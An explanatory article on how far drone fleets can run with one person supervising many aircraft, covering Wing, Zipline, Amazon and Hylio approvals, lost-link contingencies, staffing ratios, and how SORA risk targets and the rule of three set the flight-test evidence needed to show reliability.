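# Trusting autonomous drones without a human operator for each aircraft

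## What does a drone's operator do, and what would it mean to do without one?

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. The drone, its ground equipment and the radio link between them make up an uncrewed aircraft system. Companies and public agencies use drones to inspect infrastructure, survey farmland, support emergency crews and deliver parcels. The United States had more than 860,000 registered drones in August 2024, according to the *Drone Integration BVLOS Concept of Operations* (2025) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the country's aviation regulator. Until a few years ago, a person typically stood outdoors near a commercial drone and steered it with a pair of joysticks. Software now does much of that person's work, and on some delivery services it does all of the steering. Law and company practice have changed more slowly, and in many places each aircraft still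 has its own human operator.

The operator is the person who controls or supervises a drone in flight. (The firm that runs the flights is the operating company.) The pilot in command has final authority over a flight and legal responsibility for it, but someone else may do the steering. A National Academies glossary, for example, has an entry for a person who works the controls of a small drone under the supervision of the pilot in command. There may also be nobody steering. *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations*, a NASA white paper (Lacher, 2025), uses "pilot" for whoever has command of the flight, even if that person cannot move the control surfaces from the ground station and can give only high-level guidance.

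Pilots have to see and avoid other aircraft, and aviation rules long assumed that they would do it from the cockpit. The FAA kept this duty in its first rules for small drones, which took effect in August 2016. The rules therefore required the remote pilot to keep the drone in view, which limits where the pilot can stand. This is called flying within visual line of sight. When a drone flies beyond visual line of sight, its operator can't see it directly and needs another way to find other aircraft and keep clear of them. This is called detect and avoid, and it can be done by software, a person or both.

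### A delivery flight, step by step

Wing, a delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, flies light foam aircraft that rise like helicopters and cruise like aeroplanes. In an example from Wing (2021), a customer with a cold orders medicine from a pharmacy, and a drone carries it 7 kilometres to their home.

People do some of the work before an order arrives. On the opening day of one Wing site, the manager inspected each drone and set it on its charging pad. The twelve drones then ran an automated check, all rising about four feet off the ground at once.

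Software plans the flight by computing a route around obstacles and restricted airspace. At Zipline, an American company that builds and flies its own delivery drones, each aircraft also books its route in a traffic management system before launch to avoid conflicts with other flights, according to the company's *Safety Facts*.

Launch approval is also automatic, so nobody signs off on individual flights. Wing's drone runs its pre-flight checks and does not take off if it detects a fault. Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for Wing's Hummingbird, a drone of about 15 pounds, either the design or a limit in the flight manual must also prevent takeoff if the radio link is below the minimum standard. The pilot in command can stop further launches by pausing the whole service.

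The drone typically cruises at 150 feet and flies at up to about 60 miles an hour, according to Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*. Its pilot may be several states away. In *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, Blanks describes an office that resembles an air traffic control centre, where the pilots have no joystick and no picture from the drones' cameras. They monitor the flights' progress, the weather, other air traffic and system health, and respond to alerts.

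Drone flights once required extra people along the route, called visual observers, to watch for crewed aircraft from the ground. Zipline obtained a waiver to fly without them and replaced them with an onboard detect-and-avoid system, as FLYING's *Zipline Flies Without Ground Observers Under ‘Holy Grail’ of Drone Approvals* recounts. The system uses small microphones to detect aircraft in any direction up to 2 miles away, according to FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries*. The drone also receives ADS-B, the radio signal by which many aircraft broadcast their position, but the microphones are important because some aircraft don't broadcast anything.

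At Wing, the pilot shares this task. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tracked the eye movements of six Wing pilots using a delivery simulator. The pilots had to spot a crewed aircraft on the traffic display, follow its path relative to the drones and judge whether to pause the service. They looked at that display more than at anything else, including the screen that showed their own drones.

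The same pilots were slower to respond to changes in the weather. About 52 minutes into each hour-long session, the experimenters replaced the airport weather report with a bad one. In some sessions the reported wind rose from 12 knots to 22, in a line of coded text; in others the new report showed low cloud. The right response was to pause. The pilots knew roughly when to expect an update, yet they often took some time to notice it, and a few had still not paused when the experimenters questioned them minutes later. There were only six pilots. The experimenters also showed the report as a plain text slide, because the pilots' usual weather tools show only real conditions, and the slide may account for the delay as much as the pilots do.

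*Personnel Selection, Roles, and Training for sUAS* (Scheff, Sadler and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to divide the work. A small team watches the weather for the whole company and closes off areas, and software keeps every drone out of them, so the human effort no longer grows with the number of aircraft.

At the customer's house, the drone comes down to about 25 feet, hovers, lowers the package on a tether and flies home. According to DroneDJ, the pilot's last job is to check on a monitor that each drone has landed properly on its charging pad, and to send a ground worker to move it if it has not.

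### When the flight does not go to plan

Much of the case for keeping a person on duty rests on flights where something goes wrong. Lost link, the loss of the radio connection between a drone and its operator, is a problem for that argument because the operator can do nothing until the connection returns. In Marchbank's *The unseen hand*, the human-factors researcher Alan Hobbs points out that no link works all of the time. The drone therefore needs a contingency behaviour, an action it takes by itself when something goes wrong, such as returning or landing. The FAA requires the Hummingbird to start a predetermined action automatically and immediately when the link is lost, and Wing must describe that action in the flight manual.

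A partial failure can be worse than a complete one. Marchbank recounts the loss of a US Air Force Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, in North Dakota in August 2021. The workstation on the ground locked up. The drone was programmed to return to base after such a failure, but the pilot did not cut the link, and it arrived too high, missed the runway and flew into the ground. Air Force investigators concluded that it would have made a normal approach if the pilot had cut the link, so the programmed return still depended on a person.

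The drones respond differently to faults on board. Wing's drone can abandon the delivery and return, or make what the company calls a contingency landing, a slow descent towards trees, fields or other places where people are less likely to be. Zipline's aircraft releases a parachute and sounds an alarm on the way down. At both companies, the software starts the landing and people collect the aircraft afterwards.

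The operator can also intervene during a flight. Zipline's *Introducing the future of remote operations for commercial drones* mentions bad weather and an unexpected aircraft as reasons for a pilot to override a flight path. As a condition of approving the Hummingbird, the FAA requires Wing to show by test that the pilot can override the drone's programming in any phase of flight to resolve a potentially unsafe situation.

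### Three meanings of "without an operator"

People who talk about drones without operators may mean that no one flies the aircraft by hand, that no aircraft has its own dedicated operator, or that no person is involved at all.

The most familiar way to reduce an operator's role is to automate the steering. A surveyor can draw a grid on a tablet and watch the drone fly it, but each aircraft still has its own operator.

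Giving up the dedicated operator changes the staffing, which is usually written as a ratio of people to aircraft. One person for one aircraft is 1:1, one person for N aircraft is 1:N, and a team of m people sharing N aircraft is m:N. United States rules limit a remote pilot to one small drone at a time unless the FAA waives the limit, as its *Certificate of Waiver* does for Wing. Under the working definition in Lacher, the people in an m:N operation remain responsible and accountable for every aircraft, while automation controls the flight path and makes many of the safety decisions. The ratio can change during a flight. For example, the team could hand a drone to a dedicated pilot in busy airspace and return it to the shared pool afterwards.

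Scheff and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of such a team. Five operators, each with ten drones, survey northern California for wildfires on flights of about half an hour. A light aircraft strays into the areas of two operators. One moves three drones out of its way, the other moves four, and the two then agree on how to finish the survey. Scheff and colleagues estimate that this takes ten minutes, a third of a flight, during which each of the two operators has six or seven other drones in the air.

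Removing the operator altogether would leave nobody to watch the aircraft or step in. People would still configure the software, collect aircraft that had come down and investigate why.

Another set of terms describes the person's part in each decision. A person in the loop must approve or perform an action. A person on the loop watches and can intervene. With the person out of the loop, the drone flies its mission and reports when it is over. These terms don't fix the number of drones per person, since someone can be on the loop for one drone or for twenty, but a person who must approve every action soon runs out of time as drones are added.

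The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems, a group of national aviation regulators, has a finer scale, which Scheff and colleagues summarise. It runs from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, where a person cannot intervene in real time. The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for staffing. At level 3 a person has to monitor the machine and intervene if necessary, while at level 4 the person can attend to other things until the machine raises an alert about a problem. Scheff and colleagues placed the industry between levels 2 and 3 in early 2025, and reported that some companies blamed regulation for keeping them from level 4. The scale rates each function separately, so a single number for an aircraft can mislead. Wing's drones, for example, steer themselves with no one monitoring the controls, but their pilots still kept a constant watch on traffic,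 at least in the procedures that Adams and colleagues tested.

*Pathfinding for Airspace with Autonomous Vehicles (PAAV) Tabletop 4 Final Report* (Wolter, Davikoff and Rorie, 2023) describes shared supervision as a mid-term stepping stone to full autonomy for large cargo drones. It is unclear how long this stage will last. Among Marchbank's interviewees, the airline pilot Mitchell Bannink thought that flights with no human in the loop were "not too far" away, while Cameron Devries, of the drone maker Textron Systems, expected people to stay until there was enough trust in how the software reaches its decisions.

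### Trust and reliability

This kind of trust is an attitude people have towards a drone, whereas reliability is how rarely the drone fails, usually given as failures per flight hour. A pilot's faith in a drone does not make it fail less often, and an excellent record does not reassure people who have never heard of it. Trust is calibrated when people's reliance on a system matches how well it performs.

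A pilot who stops reading the weather reports after months of uneventful flights, assuming the drones will cope, trusts them too much. Too much trust could explain the slow responses in Adams and colleagues' experiment, but a poor display would explain them equally well, and the experiment did not measure trust. A pilot who trusts drones too little intervenes needlessly, for example by landing a drone in a field when the software has already chosen a safe path around another aircraft. Scheff and colleagues note that people sometimes override automation that is right, and suggest that they do so because they are uncertain, lack trust or get little explanation of the software's choices.

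With one drone, a needless override costs a late parcel. With twenty, it also takes the pilot's attention away from the other nineteen.

Before one person may supervise several aircraft, each drone must seldom need help and must stay safe while it waits for help. The person must notice a problem in time, which is hard on a quiet shift because people monitor automation poorly when little is happening, as Hobbs observes in Marchbank, and an emergency can then startle them. The setting matters too. The thirteen pilots, controllers and other specialists whom Wolter and colleagues consulted thought that a remote pilot could handle fewer aircraft as situations became more complex. That was expert opinion about aircraft much larger than a delivery drone, but the same reasoning applies to delivery drones. Several drones may also need help at once. Ten drones that fail independently will rarely need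 the same person at the same moment, but a gust front can reach all ten together. Scheff and colleagues argue that if a company keeps enough staff on duty for that moment, it loses the savings it expected from automation.

When the FAA proposed criteria for the Hummingbird that allow up to 20 drones per pilot, the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, wanted the agency to wait for research into whether one pilot could safely manage several drones. It also wanted a second person who could always intervene. The FAA replied that Wing would have to demonstrate the design in flight tests at the highest ratio of drones to pilots, including tests with deliberate failures, and without a pilot of exceptional skill or alertness. Such tests show how the drone and the pilot perform together, which a failure rate alone does not, but they are a weaker guide to how alert the pilot will be after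 months without a problem.

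## Where does one person already supervise many drones?

One person already supervises several drones in parcel delivery, light shows and crop spraying. Utilities and police forces also run large fleets from central offices, though each person there may not have many drones in the air. An approval can also permit far more drones per pilot than a pilot supervises on an ordinary day.

### Parcel delivery

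Wing's pilots in Christiansburg, Virginia, were once limited to two drones each, and the company asked to raise the limit to eight for times of high demand, according to the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision*. Later criteria for the Hummingbird allow up to 20 per pilot. Australian approvals let one pilot oversee up to 50 drones in the air at a time, according to Warwick's *Australia Leads Wing's Latest Drone Delivery Expansion*. Wing ended its Australian service in early 2026, so it no longer uses that permission for deliveries there (Nelson, 2026, *Wing quietly axes Australian drone delivery operations*).

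Some American approvals have equal or higher limits, but for other kinds of flight. An FAA waiver for the summer of 2025 let Wing fly 50 drones per pilot on sites closed to outsiders. The drones had to stay below 200 feet unless Wing first filed a notice to other pilots. They flew to set points and stayed there until someone confirmed by eye that they were in the right place.

Another FAA waiver, valid from September 2025 to September 2029, raises the limit to 100 drones and covers flights beyond visual line of sight and over people. But Wing may not carry anyone else's property for payment on flights beyond visual line of sight, so one pilot can't run 100 shop deliveries under this waiver. Wing must also post enough visual observers to watch the airspace for two miles around every drone, so flying 100 drones takes many more people than one pilot.

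The pilot's screen must show eight values for each drone, including its position, battery condition and link strength. For 100 drones, that is 800 values, more than anyone could follow. The waiver also requires alerts for problems such as a lost link, an intruding aircraft or a drone leaving its permitted area, and the drones must be able to take emergency actions automatically. The drones follow routes the company planned in advance, but the pilot may fly one manually if necessary.

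These limits don't show how many drones a Wing pilot has in the air on a typical day. DroneXL's *Wing* (2026), a news site's running record of the company's approvals and flights, includes 30 questions that Wing did not answer. One was how many aircraft are typically in service at each launch site.

Walmart reported more than 400,000 drone deliveries by Wing and Zipline together in the 89 days to 30 April 2026, and 66 of its stores had drone service in May, which works out at very roughly 70 deliveries per store per day. A Wing drone that flies six miles each way at 60 miles an hour spends about 12 minutes in transit. If every flight took that long and the store spread them over a 15-hour day, it would have about one drone in the air on average. It would have more at busy times, but a pilot with only one store would often have little to supervise, so most of the saving in labour has to come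 from giving one pilot many stores. Blanks describes pilots who do this, covering service areas in more than one time zone.

Zipline said in written answers to DroneXL's *Zipline* (2026) that its staff monitor every flight and that nobody flies by joystick or watches live video. The answers do not include the number of drones per person. Amazon says the operator in command at its delivery service, Prime Air, sits in a control room just behind the launch pad. It has also advertised a job for a "flight monitor" to watch flights in real time. The manager of Prime Air's site in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, said in September 2026 that the site holds 20 drones and can fly ten at once, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Prime Air* (2026). That limit is for the whole site, and several people may share the work of watching the drones.

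The companies' totals show how much flying they have done, though each company counts something different.

| Company | Reported total | Limits at one site |
|---|---|---|
| Wing | More than 1 million deliveries worldwide | Up to 24 drones and 400 flights a day |
| Zipline | More than 2.5 million deliveries worldwide since 2016 (September 2026) | Up to 20 docks and 400 flights a day in Dallas-Fort Worth |
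| Amazon | More than 70,000 flights, of unstated types (August 2026) | Up to 1,000 flights a day at most sites |

Wing's delivery total has grown quickly. According to Nagle in *A rule for the future*, it was just over 600,000 in October 2025, with more than 110,000 American deliveries in the previous 90 days. Zipline's total includes flights in Africa by an older model.

The companies do not break these totals down by the number of drones per pilot, so a long record of deliveries is not evidence that any particular ratio is safe. The site limits are also a poor guide to actual traffic. Amazon's limits add up to 40,000 flights a day, according to DroneXL, and two days at that rate would roughly match the total the company had reported by August 2026. Zipline's service for the Cleveland Clinic in Beachwood, Ohio, has four aircraft and makes about 20 deliveries a week, so few that the number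 of drones per pilot hardly matters.

### Light shows

Light shows have by far the most drones per person. Companies commonly fly hundreds at a time, and the largest shows, in China, have used more than 10,000. Designers work out every drone's path beforehand, and software checks that no two paths come too close. Each drone follows its own path by satellite navigation. The person in command decides whether the weather is good enough to start and whether to stop the show once the drones are up.

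The conditions of Wing's closed-site waiver, which was not for a show, illustrate how one person can be responsible for so many aircraft. The drones are all the same model and follow planned routes inside a virtual fence. Each has an independent system to bring it down within the site if its main controls fail, and one drone's failure must not disturb the others. Everyone on the site is either part of the operation or knows about it. The pilot can therefore treat the fleet almost as a single machine.

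If a helicopter approaches a drone show, the pilot can send every drone down to the same empty field with one command. That would not work for a pilot with 100 parcel drones over a city. One drone might be hovering above a garden with a package on its tether, another crossing a main road and a third flying home on a low battery. If they all landed at once, some would come down on roads and roofs. Each drone needs its own safe place to go, and a person can't choose 100 such places in the time available, or even check the software's choices, so safety at that scale depends mostly on the software.

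A drone show lasts minutes, and its crew expects something to happen throughout. A delivery pilot, by contrast, works a long shift in which most flights need no human intervention, and the weather may differ greatly from one store to the next.

### Crop spraying

Spraying drones are much heavier than Wing's, and one pilot usually supervises far fewer of them. Hylio, a Texas manufacturer, asked the FAA to let one pilot fly three at once at night without a visual observer. Its drone has eight rotors and weighs between 55 and 165 pounds. An earlier exemption for another company had limited the pilot to one aircraft at a time. The FAA approved Hylio's request in its *Grant of Exemption* (2024), on the basis that the pilot would keep the drones in sight.

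The drones spray from about ten feet above the crop at less than 30 miles an hour. If the pilot orders the three aircraft home, the company's procedure has them first climb to different heights (20, 30 and 40 feet) so that they don't collide. Hylio called the drone "fully autonomous", but the FAA disagreed in a footnote because the system needs human involvement.

Hylio based its procedures on 15,000 flights over farms in El Salvador, Honduras and Guatemala between 2018 and 2020. The flights totaled 3,000 hours, or about 12 minutes each, and many were at night and beyond the pilot's sight. This is useful experience for such a request, but the flight count does not show how often one pilot had three drones in the air, or how often the pilot had to step in.

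More than 200 companies have since asked for the same exemption, according to NAAA, the trade association for crewed crop-spraying aircraft. NAAA had raised concerns about the safety of crop-spraying pilots, who share this low airspace, but the FAA concluded that the exemption would not make flying less safe. The FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026) counts more than 2,000 agricultural drone operators in the United States but does not report how many of them fly several drones at once.

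### Docked inspection drones and police drones

A docking station is a weatherproof box where a drone can land and recharge between flights. A power company can put one at a substation and send the drone along the same route every day, with nobody on site. This work suits one person supervising many drones because few crewed aircraft fly close to power lines, and an engineer can often look at the pictures after the drone has landed.

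Utilities, other large companies and public safety agencies already have hundreds of drones under central oversight, according to Zoldi's report on an industry meeting, *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*. The report doesn't give the number in the air at one time or the number per supervisor. A utility with 200 docked drones may have only a few flying at any moment. The speakers were also arguing for looser rules, so they had good reason to stress how much they already do.

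Police forces use docks to respond to emergency calls. A pilot can send a drone to the address and stream its video to officers on their way. Software can fly the drone there, but someone then has to decide where to look, whom to follow and when to leave. Jason Day, who writes on public safety for Autonomy Global, contrasts this "dynamic, human-directed" work with the preplanned flights of delivery companies. An officer searching for a missing child on one screen can't give the same attention to a second search.

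Zoldi reports that American public safety agencies can now get nationwide waivers for flights up to 200 feet, with no limit on fleet size. That doesn't mean one pilot may fly any number of drones. According to Unmanned Airspace, police in New South Wales, Australia, have tested patrols over a rural town with pilots based at a city airport. A force can use remote pilots in this way and still assign one to each drone.

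### Why the limits differ so much

Where one pilot supervises many drones, the pilot has few decisions to make about each one. The company plans the routes or has software compute them, and the drones are alike, so the pilot needs to learn only one set of faults and responses. The drones also fly low, where there are fewer crewed aircraft, or over ground that the company controls.

Software must also keep the drones away from each other. Air traffic controllers don't do this for low-level deliveries (FAA, *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*). In Dallas-Fort Worth, Wing and its competitor Flytrex have automated the task, and their systems coordinate thousands of flights a month. Flytrex reports no conflicts so far (McNabb, 2026, *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*). This is the company's own account, and it covers conflicts between drones,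 not with helicopters or light aircraft. If pilots had to settle these conflicts, their work would grow faster than the number of drones, because every added drone could conflict with all the others. Going from 10 drones to 20 raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190.

Crop spraying has most of the same advantages, since the drones repeat simple patterns a few feet above private land. Yet Hylio's limit is three, while Wing's closed-site limit was 50. One likely reason is that Hylio's pilot has to keep the drones in sight, and a person can follow only so many with the naked eye in the dark. Another is that Hylio asked for three. A regulator judges the operation a company proposes, so a permitted limit, including Wing's limit of 100, doesn't measure how many drones a person can handle.

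Some ratios of drones to pilots come from simulators, where a company or researcher can assign a pilot any number of drones. The study with six Wing pilots is one example. A good result in a simulator does not show that the same ratio has been safe in daily service.

### Work that remains on the ground

A ratio of one pilot to 20 drones leaves out everyone who handles the aircraft. At a Wing site in Frisco, Texas, Walmart employees brought out the orders, and a Wing worker used a tablet to match each package to the right drone, then hooked it to the tether, according to Flying's *How It's Delivered*. The pilots were about an hour's drive away. Wing has since added autoloaders, which hold a package ready for a drone to pick up and so remove part of the loader's job. Complex repairs still go to a separate workshop.

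Some of this work increases with the number of flights. Amazon has described an in-depth inspection of each drone before every takeoff, though it wrote this before it switched to its current drone, the MK30, and may have changed the procedure since. If it has not, a site that made its full 1,000 flights between 6 a.m. and 10:30 p.m. would need about one inspection a minute, however few pilots it had. Spraying has a similar limit. With three drones on 12-minute flights, one lands every four minutes on average, and someone has to refill its tank and often change its battery. At a light show, people set out the drones before the flight and collect them afterwards.

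Better equipment can do part of the handling. Zipline's older drone takes off from a launcher and is caught by a wire when it returns, according to the FAA's *Reevaluation of the Final Environmental Assessment* (2026). Its newer model flies back to a dock. Even if all its pilots work in one room, a company that serves a wide area still needs people spread across that area to fetch drones that land elsewhere.

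Delivery companies have been keener to replace visual observers than any other ground staff, because a long route needs several of them. Wing has permission to deliver without them, according to AVweb's *Drone Delivery Service Wing Gets More Flight Freedom*, and so does Zipline. Amazon has approval to fly the MK30 beyond visual line of sight with an onboard detect-and-avoid system. But Wing's waiver for 100 drones per pilot still requires observers.

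## How reliable must a drone be, and how can that be shown?

How reliable a drone must be depends on where it flies and how much harm it does when it falls. Regulators therefore start with a limit on deaths and work back to a limit on failures. A few months of flight tests can support a claim that a drone meets the looser limits. Testing against the strictest limits would take millions of flight hours, so regulators also rely on other evidence.

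### From a failure to a death

Risk studies usually calculate the danger to people on the ground by multiplying several factors. *A Novel Multi-Layer Framework for BVLoS Drone Operation* (2023) multiplies the probability that a drone crashes, the probability that it then hits someone, and the probability that the hit is fatal. If the crash probability is given per flight hour, the result is the expected number of deaths per flight hour. *Quantifying Risk of Ground Impact Fatalities for Small Unmanned Aircraft* describes a way to calculate this rate along the entire flight path, so planners can see which stretch is riskiest.

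The European target is fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who have no part in the operation. It is meant to expose them to no more risk than crewed aviation does. The target comes from the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by the same group of regulators that wrote the six-level automation scale. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the current European text, based on SORA version 2.5, in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

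The Flirtey F4.5 is a delivery drone that weighs 38 pounds and measures about two metres across. For a drone of up to three metres, EASA assumes that a crash would hit people within an area of 65 square metres, called the critical area. A dense suburb has up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, or one per 200 square metres, so the critical area would contain 0.325 people on average. At most a tenth of them are likely to be outdoors, and a drone of this weight should not break through a roof, so a crash would have about a 3 per cent chance of hitting someone. EASA treats most hits as fatal. If all of them are, the chance that a crash kills someone is also about 3 per cent.

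If the drone falls out of control once per 10,000 flight hours, the expected number of deaths per flight hour is:

0.0001 × 0.0325 × 1 = 0.00000325

This is a little over three deaths per million hours, about three times the target. The company could meet the target with a drone that fails once in 32,500 hours, or with a parachute that removes 90 per cent of the danger. A one-metre drone would meet it without either, because its critical area is a tenth of the size. Over an unsheltered outdoor crowd of 50,000 people per square kilometre, the original drone would cause about 325 deaths per million hours.

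Under SORA, companies look up a ground risk class in a table instead of doing this sum for every flight. The class depends on the drone's size and speed and the most crowded part of the area below, and each class represents roughly ten times the risk of the one below it. The class helps to set the flight's specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI and determines how often the company may lose control of a drone. The drone in the example would start in class 6, move to class 5 because most people are indoors, and usually end up at SAIL IV, where the limit is one loss of control per 10,000 hours. The example has exactly that failure rate but still misses the target because it assumes the highest population density in a band that runs from 500 to 5,000 people per square kilometre. At about 1,500 people per square kilometre, the same sum gives one death per million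 hours.

The classes also depend on the version of the method. Del Estal Herrero, Apter and Hristozov (2025), in *A Parametric Comparison of JARUS SORA 2.0 and 2.5 Ground Risk Models*, found that the newer version generally puts a flight in a higher class, sometimes three classes higher. Version 2.5 uses measured population density and no longer automatically lowers the class for keeping the drone in sight, though companies can now regain some of that reduction by watching the ground. All three worked for companies in the drone business, which have an interest in lower classes, but anyone can check the comparison against the two tables.

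### Collisions with crewed aircraft

A drone that is working perfectly can still hit a helicopter, so collision risk needs its own calculation. EASA's target is fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly keep clear of each other themselves, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

How reliably a drone must avoid collisions depends first on how often it meets other aircraft, which varies with its height, the type of airspace and the distance to airports. Suppose a drone ends up on a collision course with a crewed aircraft once in 10,000 hours. To limit collisions to one per 10 million hours, the drone's detect-and-avoid system, its operator and the other pilot must together prevent all but one in 1,000 of these potential collisions. Flying thousands of hours without a motor failure is no evidence that they can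 do this.

SORA does not yet cover collisions between two drones. EASA expects a company that flies many at once to have its own way of keeping them apart.

### What failure-free hours can show

Suppose a manufacturer flies a new drone for T hours and nothing fails. The drone may be very reliable, but the result may also be luck. If failures happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). When λ is 3/T, that chance is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. A higher rate would make zero failures even less likely, so 3/T is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

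Flying 3,000 hours without a failure therefore supports a claim of no more than one failure per 1,000 hours. Supporting a claim of no more than one failure per million hours takes about three million failure-free hours, which would take ten test drones 82 years at ten hours a day each. If one failure occurs during the test, the bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/T, and the manufacturer needs over 50% more hours to support the same claim.

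The bound is also a poor way to tell good drones from very good ones, because both would probably complete the same test without a failure. In a 3,000-hour test, the chance of no failures is 74 per cent for a drone that fails on average once in 10,000 hours, and 97 per cent for one that fails on average once in 100,000 hours.

EASA uses the same rule to set test hours for SAIL I to III. The table extends the rule to the higher levels and also lists the evidence about the drone's design that European authorities look for.

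| Level | Loss of control at most once in | Failure-free hours needed | Evidence about the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL I | 10 hours | 30 | Designer's statement |
| SAIL II | 100 hours | 300 | Designer's statement |
| SAIL III | 1,000 hours | 3,000 | Designer's statement |
| SAIL IV | 10,000 hours | 30,000 | EASA verification report |
| SAIL V | 100,000 hours | 300,000 | EASA type certificate |
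| SAIL VI | 1 million hours | 3 million | EASA type certificate |

EASA does not consider this kind of testing feasible from SAIL IV upwards. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) rules it out only above SAIL V, and calls for 30,000 hours of testing at SAIL IV in its *GM1 Article 11 Annex E*. Unmanned Airspace reports that the CAA has since been clarifying what evidence it expects under its SORA guidance.

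Regulators' failure limits for the highest-risk drone flights are too low to confirm by flight testing. In 2024, EASA consulted on design rules for these flights, including a limit of one catastrophic failure per 100 million hours at SAIL VI, the highest risk level. Several commenters called the limit arbitrary and too strict compared with crewed aviation, but EASA replied that it follows from SORA's safety target. By the rule of three, confirming the limit in flight would take 300 million hours without a catastrophic failure, so the evidence has to come from analysis of the design and tests of its parts.

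### What resets the count

The rule of three assumes that every hour tests the same thing, so hours flown before the manufacturer changes the drone may no longer count. The CAA requires an investigation after any loss of control during a test programme. If the manufacturer then modifies the design, it has to work out which earlier hours are still valid and may have to repeat the whole programme. A new model starts from zero unless the manufacturer can show that the differences don't matter.

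New software is harder to judge. A few thousand hours of use show a good deal about how quickly a motor wears out, but a programming error can go unnoticed for years until two alarms arrive in an unusual order. Every drone running that software will then respond in the same wrong way. The CAA warns that flight hours don't accurately show how reliable software is, and wants developers to analyse the code and control how they write it.

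The FAA instead prefers to test small delivery drones as a whole. When the FAA proposed criteria for the Flirtey F4.5, EASA suggested requiring a structured development process for critical software. The FAA declined, arguing that passing the whole-drone tests gives enough confidence for such a low-risk aircraft. That argument is reasonable for one 38-pound drone but weaker for the 20 drones per pilot that Flirtey planned, since one error could bring down several at once.

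When a company expands to a new city, some of its earlier flight hours may also no longer count. The test flights must cover the full range of conditions in which the company intends to fly, so hours over a flat, dry suburb are poor evidence about a windy city of tall buildings. EASA and the CAA let a company carry its record over to a more crowded area if the other conditions stay the same and the new area brings no new hazards.

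The same reasoning applies to staffing. Both agencies require the test flights to follow the procedures and crew training that the company will use in service. If a drone flew 3,000 hours with a dedicated pilot who corrected some problems before they became serious, the record measures the reliability of the drone and pilot together. If the company later assigns that pilot 20 drones, it changes one of the conditions of the test.

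### What evidence authorities accept

EASA rates a safety measure on how good it is and on how well the company has proved that, and gives credit for the lower of the two ratings. A well-designed parachute with little evidence that it works counts as a weak safety measure.

At SAIL I to III, a national authority may accept the designer's own statement that the drone meets the requirements. EASA's *Means of compliance (MoC) for the design of UAS* provides the forms for SAIL III. This is quick and cheap, but the authority relies on the designer to have done the work honestly and competently. It can ask for the supporting evidence but doesn't have to. A designer who prefers flight tests can follow EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022), which spreads the 3,000 hours over several aircraft so that the result for the whole model doesn't rest on one unusually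 well-built drone.

In the United States, the maker of a small delivery drone can receive a type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft design, by completing a durability and reliability flight-test process. The FAA calls this process the first of its kind in the world (*Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*). It cleared Matternet's M2 delivery drone to begin the tests in May 2020 (Matternet, 2020), and the M2 received its type certificate in September 2022. Later that year, Matternet also gained permission to issue airworthiness certificates for new M2s as it builds them (Crider, 2022, *Drone-maker Matternet first to receive FAA production certificate*).

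The FAA's proposed criteria for the M2 required Matternet to show by test, among other things, that the pilot could regain control after a lost link and could end a flight safely. The criteria for the Flirtey F4.5 add deliberate failures. If the drone loses satellite navigation or its radio link, it must not go out of control or leave its permitted area. Flirtey also had to run the tests with the least capable ground equipment it intended to allow, a sensible precaution against a demonstration that works only in ideal conditions.

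The type certificate covers the aircraft but not the control station, so it is better evidence about the drone than about the station. The Air Line Pilots Association had asked the FAA for control stations designed to offset long periods when the pilot has little to do. The FAA instead moved the station outside the certified design, though it still sets minimum specifications for the station and can add conditions when it approves a company's flights.

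A company can use its operating history to gain approval for riskier flights, which lets it gather evidence while it earns money. In an example that EASA and the CAA both give, a company starts at SAIL II over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without a loss of control, it may move to SAIL III and fly over areas with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre. Companies with equivalent drones, procedures and training can pool their hours, but a company can't automatically count hours flown before a major change.

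### What is known about failure rates

Many published risk studies assume a failure rate instead of measuring one. *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022) explains that manufacturers may have precise figures but do not release them, so researchers have relied on expert opinion. Ford and McEntee (2010) assumed one failure that leaves no control per 100,000 flight hours and one that leaves some control per 10,000. Stevenson and colleagues (2015) assumed one accident per 100,000 hours over suburbs and one per 10,000 over cities.

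Petritoli and colleagues (2018) used real failure data to estimate failure rates for a commercial drone and its components. But *Risk Analysis of Unmanned Aerial System Operations in Urban Airspace* (2022) points out that they did not disclose the data. Other researchers therefore can't check how many hours or failures the estimates are based on.

These assumptions can decide whether a flight looks safe. According to *Developing 3D Virtual Safety Risk Terrain for UAS Operations* (2023), most studies use between one catastrophic failure per 100,000 hours and one per million. In the suburban example above, a rate of one per 100,000 hours gives about 0.3 deaths per million hours, well within the target, but the example's original rate of one per 10,000 gives about 3. *Developing 3D Virtual Safety Risk Terrain* therefore repeats its calculations with a range of rates, which is more honest than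 choosing one but doesn't establish which is right.

Delivery totals don't show that drones are reliable enough either. Wing has made more than a million deliveries. At roughly 12 minutes each, the transit time estimated earlier for a six-mile trip, that is about 200,000 flight hours. Even if none of those flights had killed anyone, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 15 deaths per million hours, 15 times the SORA target. Hylio's 3,000 hours in Central America would be enough for SAIL III if no loss of control occurred, but the flight total doesn't show whether any did.

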